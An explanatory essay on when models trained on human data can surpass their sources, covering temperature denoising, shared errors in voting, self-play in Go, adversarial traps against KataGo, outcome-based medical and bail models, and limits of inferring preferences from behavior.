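They assume that *k* experts answer questions, that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data. The best imitator then gives each answer *y* to a question *x* with the average of the experts' probabilities:

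*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

A model's expected score is the sum of its probabilities multiplied by the value of each answer. If the probabilities are averages, the score must be an average too:

*R*(*f*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

Under these assumptions, a faithful imitator scores the average of its sources, so it can never score higher than the best one. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the imitator scores 60%.

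However, developers can change how a trained model chooses its answers, usually by lowering a setting called temperature, τ. A common version raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, the one most common among the experts. Lowering the temperature therefore acts as a vote among the experts, even though the model was trained only to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does.

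This can work even with a single source. If one expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random, the best answer is still the most probable, so the low-temperature copy no longer makes the random choices. It also works with experts who know different things. Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in the opening and moves at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse. In either phase, one player's random choices are spread over many moves while the other player always picks the best one, so the copy plays both phases well.

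### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on game records from Lichess, a free chess website, using only games by players rated below a set maximum. A rating is a number that summarizes a player's strength. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board or the rules.

The researchers then estimated the networks' own ratings from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they had learned from, as the theory predicts.

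The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and then make a serious mistake at a critical moment. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move in such a position may still be a good one.

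The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes many random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found that the data from stronger players had less varied moves in common positions.

Shared errors would explain the result. If most players rated 1500 overlook the same kind of threat, the most common move will fail to address it. But less variety doesn't prove that the remaining errors were shared, because players also agree more when they all find the right move.

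### When the most popular answer is wrong

Two groups of experts can be equally accurate, and copies of their judgment can still be very different. Suppose a question has four possible answers and every expert chooses the right one 40% of the time. In one group, the errors are spread evenly, so each wrong answer gets 20%. In the other, the experts share a blind spot, and all their errors fall on the same wrong answer, which gets 60%.

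| Temperature | Copy is right when errors are scattered | Copy is right when errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the two copies get the same score. Lowering the temperature removes random error, which makes one copy right every time, but it also strengthens a blind spot, which makes the other wrong every time.

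More voters don't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Let *S* stand for everything the voters have in common, such as their training and methods, and let *p*(*S*) be the chance that one voter is right given those influences. Apart from *S*, the voters make their errors independently. As their number grows without limit,

P(majority is wrong) → P(*p*(*S*) < ½).

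If shared influences push each voter's chance of being right below one half on 10% of questions, the majority of even an infinitely large panel will be wrong on those questions. If the influences never do this, the majority still becomes correct as the panel grows, but more slowly. Correlated errors therefore harm a large panel mainly when they make the wrong answer more popular than the right one.

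The same thing happens when the voters are AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes did not always identify which one. The result doesn't show why the models shared errors. They may have learned them from the same human texts, or they may all have chosen wrong options that were written to look correct.

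Developers also let one model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), models that reasoned before answering were wrong less often, but their remaining errors were more concentrated on the same answers, so the answers being voted on varied less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to add variety on competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. It concluded that this does not work and that the accuracy of each attempt matters much more.

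### Selecting and combining sources

An imitator can beat its sources in ways other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an imitator can do better than its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each by training small language models on invented facts written by simulated experts, so they knew exactly what each expert had got right.

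Abreu and colleagues state that denoising, the voting effect described above, requires experts' errors to be uncorrelated. In their test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

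The requirement is somewhat stricter than necessary, since the *Odds Law* theorem allows some correlation as long as the right answer stays the most popular. But Abreu and colleagues doubt that people usually meet it, because people outside a field often share misconceptions about that field.

Selection can still help in that case, because experts tend to write more about what they know. Suppose lawyers write 70% of the texts that answer a legal question, and 90% of their answers are right. Everyone else repeats the same popular mistake. The right answer then appears in 63% of the texts, so a model that picks the most common answer will be right. If lawyers wrote only 30% of the texts, the right answer would appear in 27% and the model would repeat the mistake.

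Selection also removes the limit on faithful imitators, because that limit holds only when every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For example, a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's will each score 60% on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. If each has written only about their own field, a model that imitates them perfectly will score 90%, even at a temperature of 1.

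For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires the average of

(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b)

to be above zero, where *r* is how well an expert does on a question and *g* is the probability that the expert is the one who answered it in the training data. In other words, the better expert on a question also has to be the one who tends to write about it. In their experiment, simulated experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, provided that there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

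Giving experts more weight can protect a model from a blind spot among the public, but not from one among the experts. If lawyers all misread a law, giving their judgments more weight makes the model more likely to repeat the error. The radiologists who missed the gorilla, for example, were the right specialists to ask about a chest scan.

Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows the city where a person was born and another knows which country the city is in, a model trained on both could work out the country of birth. This was harder in the experiments. On questions that combined facts from different experts, accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact first.

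The experts in this last test made no errors, so the test doesn't show that combining knowledge can correct a shared error. If the expert on cities had put a city in the wrong country, the model would have combined a true fact with a false one and reached a wrong answer that no person had written down. A model could sometimes detect an error if two facts from different fields contradicted each other, but the experiment did not test this.

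Abreu and colleagues say that their framework also leaves out skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do. Zhang and colleagues write of their chess result that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's abilities.

### The imitation ceiling

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) asks whether human performance is a ceiling for models that learn by predicting what people would do. Such a model can be more accurate than the people it learned from, as Goldberg's formulas and the chess networks were, so human performance is not a ceiling in that sense.

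The theory of imitation doesn't set such a ceiling either. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, describe the usual goal as

accuracy of the model ≥ accuracy of the demonstrator − ε,

where ε is a small shortfall. This is a minimum, so it allows the model to do better. They also argue that a model usually needs to produce one good answer, which is different from reproducing the whole range of answers that people give. The average in Zhang and colleagues' proof limits a model only if it does reproduce that range.

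An imitator can also be more useful than its source without being more accurate. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that researchers usually have a goal other than surpassing the expert, such as handling much larger problems than the expert could in practice.

Shared errors still limit what a model can learn from human answers alone. If most people give the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question, training a model only to reproduce their answers won't favor the right one. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the similar point that imitation methods will reproduce an expert's mistakes if they don't allow for them.

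This ceiling applies to particular questions and can be invisible in an overall score. Suppose an exam has 100 questions. On 80 of them, each expert has a 75% chance of being right, and their errors are scattered. On the other 20, the experts share a blind spot, so each has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one. An expert averages 68 right answers (60 + 8). A copy that always gives the experts' most common answer gets 80 right, which makes it superhuman on this exam. But it gets all 20 blind-spot questions wrong, while an expert averages 8 right answers on them.

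Adding more experts with the same blind spot would leave the copy at 80 correct answers. Its training data contains the right answers to the other 20 questions, and the copy gives each of them a probability of 40% before the temperature is lowered. To identify them as right, it would need evidence other than their popularity, such as a biopsy result or the outcome of a game it played against itself.

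## Training on results instead of human judgment

Recorded results can sometimes show which popular answers are wrong. A finished game of Go, like a proof that a computer has checked, has a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, and a group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

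### Learning Go with and without human moves

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves.

Given a position, both networks estimate a probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a* and a value *v*, which predicts the winner on a scale from −1 to 1. The human-trained network learned from games on an internet Go server, with the move that the person had played as its target. AlphaGo Zero's targets came from a search. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible lines of play, concentrating on the promising ones, and recorded the share of this exploration that went to each move, π(*a*). The search usually finds better moves than the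 network's first guess, because a move that looks good now may look bad a few turns later. At the end of the game, the program recorded the result *z*, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduced

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c* × (sum of squared weights).

Reducing (*z* − *v*)² brings the predicted winner closer to the real one, and the sum over moves brings the network's choices closer to those of the search. The constant *c* sets how strongly training favors small weights. A better network improves the next search, which provides better targets, so the program can keep improving without training on human moves.

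The human-trained network was better at predicting people. It picked the move that a professional had played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a self-play network of the same size. But AlphaGo Zero was the better player, and it beat the program that used the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training. (The paper is inconsistent about which network was better at predicting the winners of professional games. Its text favors the human-trained one, but the errors it lists are lower for self-play.)

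After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had learned partly from human games. This score overstates the benefit of leaving out human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points to a program's rating. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

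AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. The best evidence is therefore the comparison between networks of the same size, where the network that predicted human moves less accurately played better.

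Self-play led to many of the ideas that people had already found. AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that professionals use, but later it more often played variations they had not known. Self-play also helped expose a likely blind spot. Professionals had long taught that invading an opponent's corner at the 3-3 point early in the game was a mistake, but they began to do it themselves after AlphaGo Master used it against them. A network trained only to imitate their earlier games would have learned to avoid the move.

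### Search that stays close to human play

A program that plays unlike people can be hard to learn from and work with. A self-driving car at a four-way stop, for example, has to follow human drivers' conventions, even if cars trained together could invent a faster system. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to explain why they wanted programs that are both strong and human-like.

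Their method starts with a network that imitates people and gives each move *a* a probability τ(*a*). A search then estimates the move's value, *Q*(*a*). The program chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to maximize

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)).

The expression on the left is the expected value of the program's play. The sum after λ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same form as AligNet's loss and measures how far the program departs from the imitation network. A larger λ penalizes departures from human play more heavily.

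At the best mixture of moves, shifting a little probability from one move to another brings no gain. This requires *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)) to be the same for every move, which gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ).

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people usually play move A, but move B gives a better chance of winning:

| Move | Share of people who play it | Chance of winning | Program's choice at λ = 0.1 | Program's choice at λ = 0.02 |
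|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.50 | 60% | 3% |
| B | 20% | 0.60 | 40% | 97% |

At λ = 0.1 the program still prefers the human favorite, while at λ = 0.02 it nearly always plays the better move.

The formula also shows that staying close to human play corrects an error much more easily when some people avoid it than when nearly everyone makes it. Suppose only one person in a thousand plays B, and the moves' chances of winning are unchanged. The program then plays B 0.3% of the time at λ = 0.1, and 13% of the time at λ = 0.02. If the imitation network gives B a probability of zero, the program never plays it at any λ above zero, however good the move is.

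In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an ordinary tree search. It makes a similar tradeoff but measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula describes those programs only roughly. Their chess networks imitated Lichess players with particular ratings. The table gives the share of human moves that each program predicted correctly.

| People to predict | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull toward human play |
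|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Most settings improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games against the imitation network alone and also predicted human moves better. This is probably because good players think ahead and the imitation network doesn't. The network trained on players rated about 1900 played worse than those players in all but the fastest games, so adding search brought it closer to them. The gain in prediction was also larger for stronger players, who presumably plan further ahead. But when the pull toward human play was too weak, the programs predicted human moves worse than the imitation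 network alone did.

Human-like play can also help a program win when it has to predict what other players will do, as in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players form and break alliances and reveal their moves at the same time, so a good plan depends on what the others choose. Jacob and colleagues used a version without messages between players. At λ = 0.1, their program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no pull toward human play and also predicted human moves better.

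But the program considered at most 30 actions per player on each turn, all drawn from the imitation network, so it had little chance of finding a good action that people almost never choose, even at a very low λ.

A learner can also follow people at first and rely on its own results later. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that keeps comparing the learner's performance with the expert's and uses the expert's example only while it seems to help. The method earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method that learned without an expert. Human examples can speed up learning even if the expert isn't very good, as long as the learner also sees the results of its own actions.

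### Traps that beat superhuman Go programs

Learning from results removed some human errors in Go, but it left errors that people can easily see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned from self-play. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training, but in the games it could only make legal moves.

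The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late. People can easily understand the threat. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trap from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. The same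 player even won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any person. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it in a three-game match in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start (이, 2026, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*). The trap therefore exploits a specific error rather than generally weak play. Superhuman chess programs have gaps too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions collections of peculiar problems that are difficult for them but that people can reason out.

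KataGo's developer tried to fix this by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but a new adversary, adapted from earlier ones, won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move.

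Tseng and colleagues then trained a KataGo network and its adversary against each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, still won 81% of the time when the program used a moderate amount of search. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was poor at following a ring around the board, but the trap still worked.

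Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People can hardly tell these variations apart and have no more trouble defending against one than another, but the programs had to learn each one almost as if it were new. The programs seem to have learned particular positions but not the general idea, which amateurs pick up quickly.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes these errors. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same habits and gaps. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, misjudging a ring never loses either one a game, so training doesn't correct the error. The recorded results were all correct, but they didn't cover the positions that mattered. Ideal self-play, with unlimited exploration, would eliminate such errors, so the problem comes from which games a real program plays.

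### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Medical results are rarely as clear as the outcome of a game, but an AI can often learn from something better than a doctor's opinion. One example is osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that damages the joint. Radiologists usually grade its severity from an X-ray, using a scale from 1957. Obermeyer points out in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies examined coal miners in Lancashire, England, and didn't mention their race or sex.

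In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the pain worse. The grades might also miss damage inside the knee.

Obermeyer, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training a network on the same kind of X-rays that radiologists grade, but to predict how much pain each patient reported. If a radiologist graded a knee 2 out of 4 but the patient rated the pain 9 out of 10, the network learned from the patient's rating. The data included more than 35,000 images from over 4,000 patients, almost 20% of whom were Black, according to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021). The researchers set aside 1,295 patients for the final test.

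They then calculated how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity accounted for. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain than other patients on average, but only 6 points more than other patients with equally severe disease, severity would account for 40% of the gap. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the actual gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The network's scores also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the pain gap between income groups as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

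A network that perfectly copied the radiologists' grades would have accounted for only 9%, however many X-rays it had learned from. The difference could affect treatment, because doctors use severity to decide who qualifies for a knee replacement. Obermeyer reports that, among patients with severe pain, using the network's scores would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify. Results from the additional operations would be needed to establish whether they help.

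Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, concluded that "the pain is in the knee". That is probably true for part of the gap, but the percentages alone can't prove it, because networks can detect a patient's race in an X-ray. A network could also shrink the unexplained gap just by recognizing Black patients and predicting more pain for them. The researchers found that training on a diverse group gave better results than training on an equally large group without minority patients. That fits both explanations, since a network needs a diverse group to learn either unfamiliar kinds of damage or a link between race and pain. Comparing patients of the same race is a better test, because recognizing race can't improve the network's predictions within that group.

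### Testing for heart attacks

Results can also reveal doctors' errors in choosing whom to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied patients who came to an emergency department and might have had a heart attack. Tests for a blocked artery are expensive and carry some risk, so doctors have to choose which patients get them.

The researchers trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested. They trained it to predict whether the test had led to treatment for a blockage, such as a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open). The model could then estimate the risk for any patient from information available when the patient arrived.

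Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these tests rarely found anything to treat. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors, because we would expect a hospital that profits from testing to test too many patients at every risk level.

Doctors probably shared some of these errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. They could then overlook a high-risk patient with unusual symptoms.

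But the doctors may have had information that the model lacked. For example, a doctor can see that a patient looks well and may have a good reason to skip the test. To check this, the researchers compared shifts of doctors, because some shifts test more than others and patients don't choose their shift. Patients whom the model rated high-risk were less likely to die if they arrived during a shift that tested more. If doctors had been skipping only unnecessary tests, more testing should not have made this difference.

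### Bail decisions and selective labels

The heart attack study needed this extra step because its training data had no test results for patients whom doctors had decided not to test. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when human decisions determine which cases have a recorded result.

The problem is easiest to see in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or has to wait in jail for the next court date. New York law requires judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant won't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. But a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the model could learn only from defendants whom judges had released.

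Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty have family in the courtroom, which the judge can see but the file doesn't mention. If released, 10% of the defendants with family present would miss court, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases everyone with family present and ten of the others.

| Group | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Released by the judge | Missed court after release |
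|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family present | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| No family present | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

Ten of the 60 released defendants missed court, so a model given only the files will learn a risk of 17%, but the true risk for all 100 defendants is 30%. The model learns *P*(misses court | file, released), while a court that wants to replace the judge's decision needs *P*(misses court | file). More data of the same kind would not close the gap. If the court released all 100 because the model rated them low-risk, about 30 would miss court, compared with the 17 or so that the model had predicted.

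Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using differences between judges. Some judges release more people than others, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so different judges' defendants should be similar on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, 14 of whom miss court. The researchers can let the model choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80, so the model did better at the same rate of release. The researchers know whether the ten people missed court because the lenient judge released them.

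In this kind of test, the model chose better than the judges. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers estimated that following the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These larger estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they also require assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

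The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Like Goldberg's formulas for psychologists, this model did better than the people it copied. This suggests that where the judges' decisions differed from what the file predicted, much of the difference was random error and not useful private knowledge. The model did worse than the one trained on results, as one would expect if the judges also had errors in common.

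Comparing judges can show what would happen if a court jailed some of the people whom lenient judges release, but it can't show how defendants whom no judge releases would behave if freed. The Go programs had a similar gap, since self-play gives results only for positions that the program and its copy choose to enter. In both cases, the results are missing because of the decisions that researchers want to improve.

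The best solution is to record results for everyone. The knee study largely avoided selective labels because its participants had X-rays and answered questions about pain, whatever a radiologist thought of their knees. Hospitals can likewise find out about deaths whether or not a doctor ordered a test. Where results can't be recorded for everyone, a hospital could test a small random sample of patients whom doctors would normally send home, although this costs money and exposes some people to unnecessary tests. Releasing defendants at random would be much harder to justify, so courts will probably have to rely on differences between judges.

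### When the recorded result is biased too

Obermeyer argues that algorithms "should learn from nature, not humans". But people also produce most records of what happened. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and diagnoses depend on whether patients can see a doctor, so a model can predict these records perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

The best-known example comes from another study Obermeyer led. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from specially trained nurses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. This seems sensible because care usually costs more for sicker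 people.

But American health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose one of two equally ill patients receives $8,000 of care and the other receives $6,200. A model that predicts both amounts exactly will still rank the first patient as needing more help. In the real data, the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so testing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically for the program, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

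The bias came from many earlier decisions and obstacles, such as whether patients had insurance, whether they could take time off for an appointment and how doctors treated them. The model wasn't imitating people in the usual sense, because it wasn't trained to match doctors' opinions. As with any shared error, adding more patients from the same health system wouldn't remove the bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the target and kept the rest of the method the same. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when they trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained it to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. The new target is closer to what the program was meant to measure, though it can miss unrecorded illnesses in patients who never see a doctor.

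This objection does not make human labels safer, because doctors' opinions can reflect the same unequal treatment. Results also have the advantage that researchers can often compare one kind with another. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the flaw in the cost model by checking its scores against chronic illnesses and laboratory measurements, such as blood sugar. If the only record had been doctors' ratings of need, and the doctors had all underestimated the same patients, the researchers would have had nothing to check the ratings against.

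Using many results at once doesn't remove the problem. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delphi-2M, a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicts when a person is likely to develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, and it learned from the diagnoses people later received rather than from doctors' forecasts. It made useful predictions for 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining, so it had learned more than the habits of one country's doctors.

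Still, Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how the records were collected. UK Biobank combines information from hospitals, family doctors and the participants themselves, but not every source is available for every person. Some diseases, such as blood poisoning, appear mostly in hospital records. The model therefore predicted a higher risk of them for people whose earlier diagnoses also came from hospitals, partly because their blood poisoning was more likely to be recorded in the data. Before a hospital uses such a prediction to choose whom to treat, it needs to check the risk in a group of people who all have complete records from the same sources.

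## Inferring what people want by modeling their mistakes

Many decisions, such as which job to take or which city to move to, have no recorded result that shows whether the choice was right. An AI system can observe what people choose, but some of those choices are mistakes. If the system also knew what kinds of mistakes people make, it could infer from a flawed choice what the person was trying to achieve, and then find a better way to achieve it.

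*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that imitated the student would start the next paper just as late. A system that assumed the student made no mistakes might conclude that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A system that accounted for this could infer that the student wanted to finish on time, and suggest an earlier start.

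### The exponential choice model

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a score to each result, and searches for behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way. It starts with someone's behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Since people don't always choose the best option, the method also needs a model of their errors. The usual one makes the probability of a choice *a* proportional to the exponential of its value:

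P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the total reward that the person can expect after choosing *a*, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two options, the formula can be turned around to give the difference in value:

*Q*(A) − *Q*(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

Suppose two phone plans offer the same service. Plan A advertises a lower price but adds fees, so it costs $5 a month more than plan B. If β were 0.5 per dollar and people made only the random errors the formula allows for, 92% of them would choose B, and the formula would correctly give B an advantage of about $5.

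But suppose most people overlook the fees, and 80% choose A. The formula then gives ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.5, or an advantage of $2.77 for A. The system infers that people like something about plan A enough to pay extra for it, so it will keep buying them the worse plan.

More data makes the system more certain of this false conclusion. The true explanation, that B is worth $5 more to people than A, gives each choice of A a probability of 8%, while the false explanation, that A is worth $3 more, gives it 82%. After ten choices, eight of them for A, the evidence favors the false explanation by about seven million to one. This happens because the formula accounts for random errors but not for errors that people share, so it counts a shared error as a preference.

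*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people who made various systematic mistakes and measured how much less accurately a system inferred what they wanted when it assumed the mistakes were random. Its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the people's behavior and kept its initial guess.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a more accurate model of human behavior would not be enough to infer what people want. He makes the problem as easy as possible by giving the system unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system then has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

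The table predicts the person perfectly, but a system that followed it would make all the same mistakes. To do better, the system has to depart from the table in some places, and only the model of mistakes can identify them. Christiano therefore calls that model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because models are evaluated by how well they predict, and a model that treats the choice of plan A as a mistake can make the same predictions as one that treats it as a preference.

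Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow tasks such as driving to a destination, where people do nearly the best thing and a simple error model is roughly right. The method probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. Studying the brain may not help either. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimizes, Christiano expects it to be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they talk about what they want.

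### Different goals, identical behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior. If π is what the person does in every possible situation, then *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem states that for any behavior π and any reward function *R*, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore *R* and always produce π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behavior can't rule out any reward function.

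Suppose a customer chooses plan A over plan B, and also chooses a working phone over a broken one at the same price. Armstrong and Mindermann's three extreme explanations would be:

- The customer is fully rational. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the customer does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the highest score.
- The customer is fully anti-rational. The reward function gives −1 to whatever the customer does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the lowest score.
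- The customer is indifferent. The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner simply produces the customer's behavior.

The table adds a more realistic explanation and shows what a system would buy for the customer under each.

| Explanation | Plan the system buys | Phone the system buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | A | Working |
| Fully anti-rational | B | Broken |
| Indifferent | Either | Either |
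| Wants a cheap plan and a working phone, but overlooks fees | B | Working |

All four explanations predict every choice correctly, so watching the customer for longer would not help.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the customer's behavior is a million bits long. No correct pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior. The three extreme pairs add only a few instructions to that program, such as "give 1 to whatever the customer does", so they are about as short as a correct pair can be.

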